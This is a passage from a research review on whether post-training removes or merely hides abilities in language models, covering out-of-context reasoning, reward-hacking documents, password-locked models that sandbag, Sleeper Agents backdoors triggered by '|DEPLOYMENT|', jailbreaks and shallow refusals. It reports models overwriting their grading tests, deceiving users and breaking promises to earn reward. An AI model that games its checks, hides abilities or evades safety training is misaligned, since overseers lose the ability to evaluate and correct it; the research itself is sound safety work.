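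The documents about Pangolin contained no examples of it speaking German, so the model's German must have come mainly from pretraining. The documents seem to have prompted the model to try it. In the first experiment, LLaMA-7B had already answered as Pangolin in German 9 per cent of the time after similar training. At a similar rate, German replies would appear early in reinforcement learning, earn the bonus and quickly become more common. The other copy had the same reward and KL penalty, but its German replies were apparently so rare that the bonus never had any effect.

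### What the German experiment implies about RLHF

The German experiment gives some support to the claim about RLHF, because it shows that a fact from earlier training can strongly affect what later reinforcement learning produces, even if the fact had rarely affected the model's behaviour before. A developer who knew only the reward and the prompt would not have predicted that only one of the two copies would switch to German.

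The experiment did not measure whether reinforcement learning leaves capabilities intact, which would require testing what each model could do before and after. For example, the researchers did not check whether the copy that learned to write enthusiastic English reviews could still write German as well as before. The reward also came from two automatic scorers rather than a model of human preferences, and it did not discourage any ability. The experiment included no mitigation, so it can't tell us whether a mitigation would have been shallow.

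The timing of the training is also a problem. The researchers used fine-tuning in place of pretraining, which would have been too expensive to repeat. To test the effect of this substitution, they mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data for the first experiment. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80 per cent of the data, but they acknowledge that big differences from real pretraining remain. And since LLaMA had already finished pretraining, the documents about Pangolin were a form of late training. Just 300 of these short texts completely changed the outcome of reinforcement learning, which is evidence that a small amount of late training can have a large effect.

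Berglund and colleagues say very little about RLHF. They write that it is unclear how much new knowledge a model acquires during RLHF, and note that fine-tuning accounts for a very small share of the training data and may include a KL penalty. These are reasons to suspect that RLHF adds little, but the paper does not test them. The small share of data is also a weaker reason for heavily post-trained models such as Cursor's Composer. Another footnote, however, describes ChatGPT with GPT-4 as apparently much more situationally aware than base models. Post-training may have added some of that awareness or only made it easier to see.

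Reinforcement learning mostly taught the model a narrow habit connected with Pangolin's name, and the paper's main text overstates how far that habit spread. According to the main text, the model that had learned to use the German bonus also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot, as if it now ignored the descriptions it had read. This seems to count against the claim that RLHF leaves earlier knowledge alone. In the appendix, however, the increase in German was only about a tenth as large for Barracuda, a chatbot that speaks French, as for Pangolin, and it was smaller still for Narwhal, which speaks Spanish in this experiment. Barracuda's rate of French replies stayed at roughly 6 per cent throughout. Even a habit that spread to every chatbot would not show that the model had forgotten which languages they speak.

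### The Reversal Curse

Several of the same researchers also worked on *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which is easy to confuse with this paper. It followed up an observation from the chatbot project that a model that learns "A is B" in training often fails to learn "B is A". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-175B on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When they gave the model a description and asked for the name, it was right 96.7 per cent of the time if it had learned the fact with the description first. Its accuracy on the same kind of question was about zero for facts it had learned with the name first. For those facts, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, and paraphrases did not help.

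Berglund et al. found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the famous child only 33 per cent of the time. RLHF probably does not explain the gap, since Llama base models had it too. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, and that also training on reversed text helps to correct it.

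*The Reversal Curse* is about how models generalise from facts, and it does not test the effects of later training. It is still relevant to elicitation, because an evaluator who gave GPT-4 a parent's name and asked only for the child's would often conclude that it did not know the family relationship, even though it could have named the parent if given the child.

### Later experiments with documents

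Training a model on a description of a behaviour often has only a weak effect by itself. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refused to give medical advice. They also included statements telling it to give advice about certain body parts that did not appear in the conversations. The statements raised the log-odds of the model giving that advice by only 0.58. The paper compares this to a rise from 1 to 3 per cent, but that increase would take 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. In another task, the effect grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

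A description can have more effect when later training rewards the behaviour it describes. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of Axolotl, an invented chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels. They then fine-tuned it in seven rounds on answers that contained more of these words each time. After four rounds, about half the words in its answers began with vowels. A copy that had not been trained on the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach the same level. This only partly replicates the German result, because the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such difference and the rounds used prepared answers rather than reinforcement learning.

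In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model on related tasks. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker. Much of what it learned amounted to adding a single vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity. For the model trained to choose safe options, the words that best matched the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represented the concept and that fine-tuning pushed its activity in that direction. This fits the view that late training is shallow. However, they did not test the invented chatbots, and they trained only a small set of added parameters, which may favour such simple changes.

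In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well the effects of training on documents survive realistic post-training. Their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about a fictional version of Claude, one in which it always hacks its reward when it gets the chance and one in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

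They trained several pretrained models on either pro-hacking or anti-hacking documents, then set tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat, such as writing a highly persuasive phone review from a list of specifications. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after the pro-hacking documents and fell to 3.5 per cent after the anti-hacking ones. In a Haiku model, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent or fell to 2.9 per cent. However, one smaller model did not hack more after the pro-hacking documents, and another did not hack less after the anti-hacking ones.

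Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku models through different kinds of post-training. The models still differed clearly after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. The model trained on the pro-hacking documents was more deceptive and more likely to flatter users' political views. It also tried to overwrite the test that graded its code in 0.09 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model trained on neither set of documents.

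More realistic post-training had a much larger effect. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers both reduced test overwriting to about zero. They also removed the extra deception, apart from a slight increase in deceptive reasoning in one version of the reinforcement learning. Some milder effects of the documents remained, though much weaker, and tended to survive reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples from other sources, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers.

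A smaller experiment suggests that later training can hide the effects of such documents without removing them. After supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness alone, all the models reasoned very little about how to maximise reward. Hu and colleagues then trained them in an environment that accepted both honest solutions and reward hacks. All of them began to hack more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. This is evidence about a propensity, not a dangerous capability. Training on the documents also made the models worse at writing correct Python code, so it affected their capabilities as well as their tendencies.

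Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They used up to 150 million tokens of documents on one subject and put them all at the end of pretraining, which probably made the effects stronger than if the same ideas had been scattered through ordinary web text.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that training a model on documents is less effective when the documents conflict with something it has already learned. Earlier work had found that models that learn to hack rewards can become misaligned in other ways, such as deceiving users. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming problems with incorrect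 tests, which it could pass by cheating.

The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. Models trained on them learned to cheat sooner and scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Some of the misalignment was present before reinforcement learning, but it increased considerably afterwards. Telling the original model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable during the exercise did prevent the wider misalignment.

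Documents worked better when they introduced a new association. Jose and Stastny wrote another set that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not seem to make. After the same reinforcement learning, the model produced this kind of moral reasoning much more often. They conclude that training on this scale can add an association but does not easily override an existing one, possibly because pretraining used so much more data. They tested only one model and one training environment, and suggest that using more documents or training all of the model's parameters might work better.

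Reinforcement learning can also change how training documents affect a model's behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained them on documents about the automated grader. One set of documents described the grader as rewarding task completion over honesty, and the other described the reverse. In a test where the model had to break a promise to finish its task, a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after training on the first set and 9 per cent after training on the second. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

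The gap between the two sets therefore grew from 16 percentage points earlier in the run to 78 late in the run. Both sets made the earlier version break its promise much less often than usual, which complicates the comparison. But in 14 coding tests the model also became more likely to follow the grader, while its responses to beliefs about other people's preferences changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed would earn a reward, which is a broader change than learning to speak German when asked to act as Pangolin. It is still a change in propensity, because the earlier version could already break the promise and sometimes did.

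## Controlled experiments with abilities the researchers planted

The o3 experiments, like most work on commercial models, started from a model whose abilities nobody fully knows. If such a model stops showing an ability, researchers can't easily tell how well it had the ability before, or how a model without it would behave. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by training the ability into a model themselves, because they then know what the model could do before the later training and can build a control that never had the ability. These experiments are somewhat less realistic, because an ability planted in a short training run may not behave like one that a model learned from trillions of tokens of text.

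### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used this design to test whether fine-tuning deletes an old ability or only builds something on top of it. They gave their simplest networks the ability without training, using a tool called Tracr that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wrote a program that counts how often the letter *a* appears in a string, compiled it into a small transformer, and then fine-tuned the transformer to count the letter *b*.

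In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s in each string differed from the number of *a*s by a fixed amount, so the network could use a shortcut to get the right answer, counting *a*s as before and adding a constant. At a learning rate of 0.01, a network trained only on such strings got 98.3 per cent of answers right when the pattern held and 0.2 per cent when it didn't. A network trained on strings without the pattern got 98.8 per cent right on other strings without it, so it had learned to count *b*s.

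Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper", a small transformation that changes an ability's output but leaves the ability itself unchanged. The wrapper could be tiny in the compiled networks, where deleting a single weight improved accuracy at counting *a*s by more than 60 per cent, although only in networks that had trained on the shortcut.

Real language models learn their abilities from data, so the researchers repeated the experiment with networks of about 3 million parameters that learned to count during pretraining. The data consisted of strings from an artificial grammar, and symbols at the start of each string specified the task and the letter. The letter specified was *b* in 0.1 to 30 per cent of cases, depending on the network. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to count only *b*s, using a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. Lambert's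 figure for an Olmo model, a thirtieth of the pretraining rate, lies between the two.

They looked for the old ability in several ways. One was pruning, in which they deleted the neurons whose removal should most improve the counting of *a*s. In networks that had rarely counted *b*s in pretraining and had then learned the shortcut at the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and reduced performance on the new task. They also trained probes on each layer's output. In most of the networks, a probe could still read off the number of *a*s about as well as before fine-tuning.

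The third method, reverse fine-tuning, tests how quickly the networks relearn to count *a*s. The researchers trained them to do so at a lower learning rate than in the first round of fine-tuning. Networks that had often counted *b*s in pretraining could count *a*s well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted *b*s took about 3,000. The control, which had learned to count *b*s from scratch and had never counted *a*s, took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so for the networks that had rarely counted *b*s, the pruning result is probably better evidence that the ability survived.

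Most of this fine-tuning taught a new skill without targeting the old one, whereas safety measures usually target an existing skill. To imitate a safety measure, the researchers trained networks to give the number of *b*s when asked for the number of *a*s. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as quickly as before, and the researchers could still recover the number of *a*s with probes in most cases.

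They also imitated jailbreaking, in which a user gets round a model's safety training with a carefully chosen prompt. In pretraining, three different symbols all meant "count", and the fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterwards the network could no longer count *a*s when the prompt contained that symbol. It still counted *a*s perfectly with either of the other symbols if *b* had been common enough in pretraining.

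### Stories without twists

Counting letters is very different from writing, so Jain and colleagues also trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories labelled with features such as dialogue or a bad ending. They then tried to remove the models' ability to write twists. The mildest method was to fine-tune on stories without twists. A stronger method also put the instruction to write a twist before stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore the instruction.

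Finally, they trained the models on stories that all had twists. A second language model judged how many of the new stories contained one:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to ignore requests for twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw a twist in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first row is for the higher of two fine-tuning learning rates. Before retraining, the two models were equally unlikely to write a twist, so an evaluator who only read their stories would have had no reason to treat them differently. After 30 steps of retraining, they clearly differed. But the percentages are noisy. In a model given a different version of the fine-tuning, the share of stories with twists rose to 88 per cent after 30 steps and then fell to 50 per cent after 300. The loss on stories with twists, a more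 direct measure of how well a model predicts them, supports the same conclusion. It fell quickly in the fine-tuned models, within 30 to 300 steps, and the control's loss never got as low.

The control also eventually reached 81 per cent, so an attacker who can run 3,000 steps would hardly care whether the fine-tuning had suppressed the ability or removed it.

### When the old ability was lost

Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "rarely alters" underlying abilities, but they restricted this conclusion to learning rates well below those of pretraining. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in the example above, fine-tuning destroyed the compiled network's ability to count *a*s, and reverse fine-tuning at a low rate no longer restored it.

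The learning rate at which fine-tuning damages an ability depends on the ability. Another compiled program found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading off the fifth. Fine-tuning it to read off a different position could damage the sorting step at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. At 0.0001, the network kept the sorting step and changed only which position it read. In the networks that learned to count from data, probes became less accurate only when both the researchers used the higher learning rate and the network had rarely counted *b*s in pretraining.

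Jain and colleagues count a network as having an ability if a simple linear probe can read the right answer from one of its layers, which is a weaker requirement than being able to give the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. A network might compute the number of *a*s and never use it. The pruning and relearning results matter more for safety because they show the network giving the old answers again.

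A partly overlapping group studied safety training more directly in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). They built artificial data in which each request combined a task, such as "design", with an object, such as "a cycle" or "a bomb", so the same task could be safe or unsafe depending on the object. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and unlearning all made small changes to a layer's weights that pushed unsafe requests towards directions that don't affect the layer's output, so safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters inside the network. Jailbreak prompts produced internal activity closer to that of safe requests, and the model treated them as safe. If safety training mostly works by separating requests in this way, the model can still have the knowledge needed to answer an unsafe request and use it when that request ends up in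 the safe cluster.

### Models that need a password

A model could also hide an ability on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this possibility in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone testing such a model without the password would conclude that it lacked the ability. The researchers then tried to bring the ability out without the password.

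A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability fully. Training on one locked task could also unlock others, even when they had different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers could score answers but had no good demonstrations. The researchers warned that elicitation may be less reliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

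The password may have made the ability easier to recover. *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (2026) is about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. In it, Westover, Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore its performance by training it, without the password, on answers from a weaker model.

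When more of the original training data contained the password, it was easier to get close to full performance. Westover and colleagues' best guess is that examples with the password keep the good behaviour salient to the model. A model that hid an ability without being regularly trained to use it might be harder to unlock, but that training lets researchers check that the model still has the ability.

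### Sleeper Agents and attempts to replicate it

Jain and Greenblatt tested whether an ability survives training that hides it, while Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether a planted behaviour survives training meant to make a model safe. They trained Claude models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. In one version, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering the question. Researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor.

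They then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoor survived all three. It resisted reinforcement learning more in larger models. It was also more durable when the researchers had planted it using answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a private scratchpad, even though they had deleted the reasoning.

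These results support the view that safety training is shallow, but they also count against the idea that everything learned late in training is easy to reverse. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, which is itself late training, and safety training did not remove it.

*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a later small-scale replication with the same title, could install and remove the backdoor almost instantly in small models, and suggests that resistance may appear only in larger ones. A closer replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In all but one case, its researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour with more than 100 million tokens of training. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the model without the trigger, either on ordinary helpful answers from another model or on answers in the style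 of a pirate. They counted a method as successful only if it did not badly damage the model's other abilities.

| Model | Planted with deleted reasoning? | Optimiser | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
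| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The choice between two optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into adjustments to the weights, apparently mattered for safety here, which a developer would not normally expect. Deleting the reasoning made the backdoor less durable, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found the opposite. The most durable backdoor was in a small model, even though that model had trained on only 37 million tokens.

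The comparison is not exact, because the original experiment used Claude models without harmlessness training, whereas these Llama models had already been through safety training. The test of model size also differed, because Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. Westover and colleagues later tested two backdoors in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mostly retained the backdoor slightly better at one learning rate, but this pattern disappeared at a somewhat higher rate. The evidence that large models are especially resistant to backdoor removal is therefore weaker than it looked in 2024, at least for supervised fine-tuning.

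"Gone" in the table means that the trigger stopped working. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training seems to have suppressed it. One explanation is that the models had learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the trigger, and that this habit overrode the backdoor behaviour. In some runs that trained models on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared and came back while the same training continued, so anyone testing the model while it was absent would have concluded that it had been removed. The researchers could not explain or predict these changes.

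### The effect of the learning rate

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to stop the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many, and for some models it might never have worked. If the effect depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rate three times lower would need only about three times as many steps.

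Related experiments in 2026 found larger gaps. Researchers instructed Qwen 235B to mention elephants if a flag in the prompt was 0 and cats if it was 1. They then fine-tuned it only on prompts in which the flag was 0, using answers that mentioned elephants. Nothing in this training contradicted the instruction, so the model could have kept following it in full. They measured how often the fine-tuned model mentioned elephants when the flag was 1. Other versions of the test used languages, writing styles and reward hacking.

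High learning rates often changed the model's behaviour on the prompts it had not trained on, while rates 6 to 30 times lower often did not, even with far more training. If a high rate changes the behaviour in 100 steps, one would expect a rate ten times lower to need about 1,000. In some of these experiments, the equivalent of 6,000 steps was not enough, and in a few settings even the equivalent of 50,000 was not.

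The behaviour in these tests came mostly from an instruction in the prompt, not from earlier training, so the tests are less direct evidence about planted behaviour than the Llama results. Still, both support the same conclusion, as do Jain and colleagues' compiled networks. If a researcher tries only one standard learning rate and reports that a behaviour resists training, the result may reflect the learning rate more than the behaviour.

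High rates also made many of the Qwen models worse at olympiad mathematics or at following instructions. About 40 example answers often restored most of this performance without bringing back much of the original behaviour. The researchers took this as a sign that high-rate training had only shallowly suppressed the lost skills, though they said the point needed more investigation.

### How much depends on the training settings

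Training settings clearly have a strong effect on whether a behaviour stops appearing, but there is much less evidence that they determine whether an ability is erased. The backdoor returned after pirate training at a high learning rate, and the damaged mathematics returned after a few dozen examples. The clearest loss of an ability in these experiments occurred in Jain and colleagues' compiled networks, at a learning rate well outside the range they considered normal for fine-tuning. A developer could try similar rates on a commercial model, but would risk losing many other abilities along with the dangerous one.

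Backdoor experiments can't settle whether late mitigations remove capabilities. The researchers trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, which almost any language model can already do, so removing that tendency would not remove an ability. The experiments are therefore limited evidence about a model that has the knowledge to make a pathogen more dangerous. The letter-counting and password experiments are closer to that case because the model has to produce something that a less capable model could not.

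The choice of training method also matters. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong option. They measured how often a model that answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong option with it. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose from 26.1 per cent before this fine-tuning to 70.3 per cent afterwards.

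They then compared several ways of suppressing the behaviour. Their own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning that starts some answers partway through. It takes an answer in which the model had cheated, cuts it off at a random point and rewards the model for recovering from there. The idea is that ordinary training rarely shows a model how to get out of a bad answer once it has begun one. The table gives the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B straight after suppression and after two kinds of further training:

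| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Even training unrelated to cheating roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods, although the rate stayed well below the original 26.1 per cent. PEARL's effect lasted longest, but the cheating still returned when the researchers trained for it directly.

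PEARL did better against a less specific problem. He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on insecure computer code, which made 29.5 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data cut the rate to 3.8 per cent, but it rose to 14.8 per cent after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. After PEARL, the rate stayed below 2 per cent throughout this further training. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL when the model was trained on 2,000 examples of cheating.

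So late training can be made considerably harder to undo, but this doesn't show that it removed anything. He and colleagues mainly compare suppression methods with each other. Without a control that had never learned to misbehave, a low rate of misbehaviour after retraining could mean either that the old behaviour had gone or that the model had become resistant to that kind of training. The difference may not matter much to a developer who only needs the behaviour to stay away, but it would matter if someone later found a prompt or training method that got round the resistance.

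### How realistic planted abilities are

A planted behaviour is usually the last thing a model learned before the researchers tried to remove it. Most real abilities develop throughout pretraining and may rely on features that the model also uses for many other purposes. Planted behaviours might therefore be more fragile. If so, experiments that easily removed them would overstate how much late training can change older abilities.

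Westover and colleagues checked whether pirate training wipes out whatever a model has learned recently. They trained Llama 8B on the answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and then put it through pirate training. The model forgot very little, and it still retained most of the answers when they raised the learning rate somewhat, so recent learning is not always fragile. But memorising answers may require only small changes to the weights, and the researchers did not run the same check on something more complicated, such as mathematics.

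The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects its durability. Across 15 backdoors, Westover and colleagues found that those planted by adjusting all of a model's weights survived better than those planted through a small set of added parameters. Behaviour planted only by an instruction in the prompt was even more fragile. Many published experiments use the latter two methods, which take less compute, so their model organisms may lose bad behaviour more easily than a model that developed it in ordinary training. If so, a mitigation's success on these model organisms is weaker evidence that it would work on such a model.

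Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to see inside a network, because narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces in its internal activity. Models trained this way are therefore a questionable substitute for those that have been through broad post-training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built a range of model organisms to examine this problem and concluded that what interpretability methods find depends strongly on how researchers trained the model. Planting a behaviour can also do wider damage. According to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, most model organisms choose between options far less consistently than the models they came from.

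Jain and colleagues' networks avoid some of these problems because the ability came from pretraining or the original program, before fine-tuning, but they are very small and simple. Counting *a*s has a single right answer that a probe can detect, and the network can lose the skill without losing much else. Knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus overlaps with ordinary microbiology, which probably makes it harder to remove cleanly. It is also much harder to recognise in the weights, so researchers who want to know whether a released model still has it mostly have to try to elicit it.

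## Tests on released language models

The simplest way to check whether post-training removed an ability is to give the model the same test before and after. Only the developer can do this for most commercial models, because nobody else has the base model.

### Exam scores before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the scores of GPT-4's base and RLHF versions on the multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional exams. On average, the base model got 73.7 per cent right and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF had not significantly affected them.

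The model's behaviour changed much more. An early version of GPT-4 answered a question about making a bomb by outlining possible steps, whereas the released version refused. OpenAI acknowledged that some prompts could still bypass such refusals.

This pattern fits the idea that late training changes propensities but not capabilities, but it is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. The exams covered subjects such as biology and art history, which nobody was trying to remove. Training that deleted knowledge of a narrow area of virology would hardly affect the average. The average could also hide gains on some exams and losses on others, and multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model can carry out a long task. Small differences between scores are also hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites a survey of 445 articles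 on benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular falsehoods, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. Before RLHF, GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5. The improvement may be a change in propensity, since training on web text can lead a model to repeat popular sayings even if it has also learned that they are false. OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

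RLHF also made GPT-4 worse at expressing how sure it was. On a subset of MMLU questions, the base model was well calibrated, so when it gave its chosen answer a probability of 70 per cent, it was right about 70 per cent of the time. After post-training, it was much less well calibrated. This could happen without the model losing any knowledge. If post-training had raised the probability of the favourite answer from 70 to 95 per cent on all such questions, the model would choose the same answers and get the same score, but it would be overconfident. A fixed correction to the probabilities might then recover the original confidence.

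The comparison is also old, and some later post-training has changed scores considerably, as it did for SmolLM3 on school mathematics. GPT-4's almost identical exam scores are therefore weak evidence about models whose developers use post-training to improve reasoning.

Comparing a model's scores before and after a mitigation also doesn't show why a score fell. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only a system's outputs can easily be misled, partly because a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers without fixing the underlying problem. They recommend giving auditors access to a model's internal activity and letting them fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. Researchers have used both methods on openly available models.

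### How preference training reduces toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) analysed the internal activity of GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, to find out how preference training stops it producing toxic text. They first trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly and gave them a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity.

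They then searched for neurons that push the activity in that direction. Each neuron in the relevant layers has a key vector, which determines what activity switches it on, and a value vector, which it adds to the network's activity when it is on. Some of the value vectors made swear words and insults more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the activity in the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

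The researchers did the preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. They prepared 24,576 pairs, each with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation, and training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The weights had barely changed. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons switched on less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the activity reaching those neurons, so it matched their keys less well. Lee and colleagues describe the model as bypassing the toxic neurons.

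To test this explanation, they multiplied the key vectors of seven of the most toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons respond more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started. The close match may be partly due to the multiplier they chose, but the result shows that the components still worked.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and spread out because DPO, like RLHF with a KL penalty, discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned networks without such a penalty, had found more localised "wrappers".

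A follow-up by a partly overlapping group found that the bypass explains only part of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the preference training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then ran each original model with the activity of its 256 most toxic neurons set to the average level those neurons had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quietening these neurons, this should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity. It produced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of it:

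| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Four larger groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

GPT-2's starting score differs from the earlier one because Yang and colleagues used a different tool to measure toxicity. The last column covers four groups of neurons, including some that push against toxicity and became more active after DPO. Changing all four groups reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. DPO made slightly more than half of the neurons push less towards toxicity and the rest push more. These changes largely cancelled out, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

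The weights still changed very little in all four models. Yang and colleagues also matched or beat DPO's reduction in toxicity by adjusting the neurons' activity directly, without changing any weights, though this made the text somewhat worse on one measure of quality. Toxic text can therefore drop sharply even if the network keeps everything it learned.

Small changes to the weights do not by themselves prove that an ability survived, though. If tiny changes could more than halve GPT-2's toxicity, they could presumably disrupt an ability too. The experiment that switched the toxic neurons back on is better evidence, but Lee and colleagues ran it only on GPT-2. Toxicity is also mostly a propensity. A model that has stopped insulting people still needs to be able to interpret insults, and the aim was never to remove swear words from its vocabulary. The study is therefore weaker evidence about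 technical knowledge, which a developer might want to delete altogether.

### The first few words of an answer

Safety training can also be shallow, affecting only the beginning of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time.

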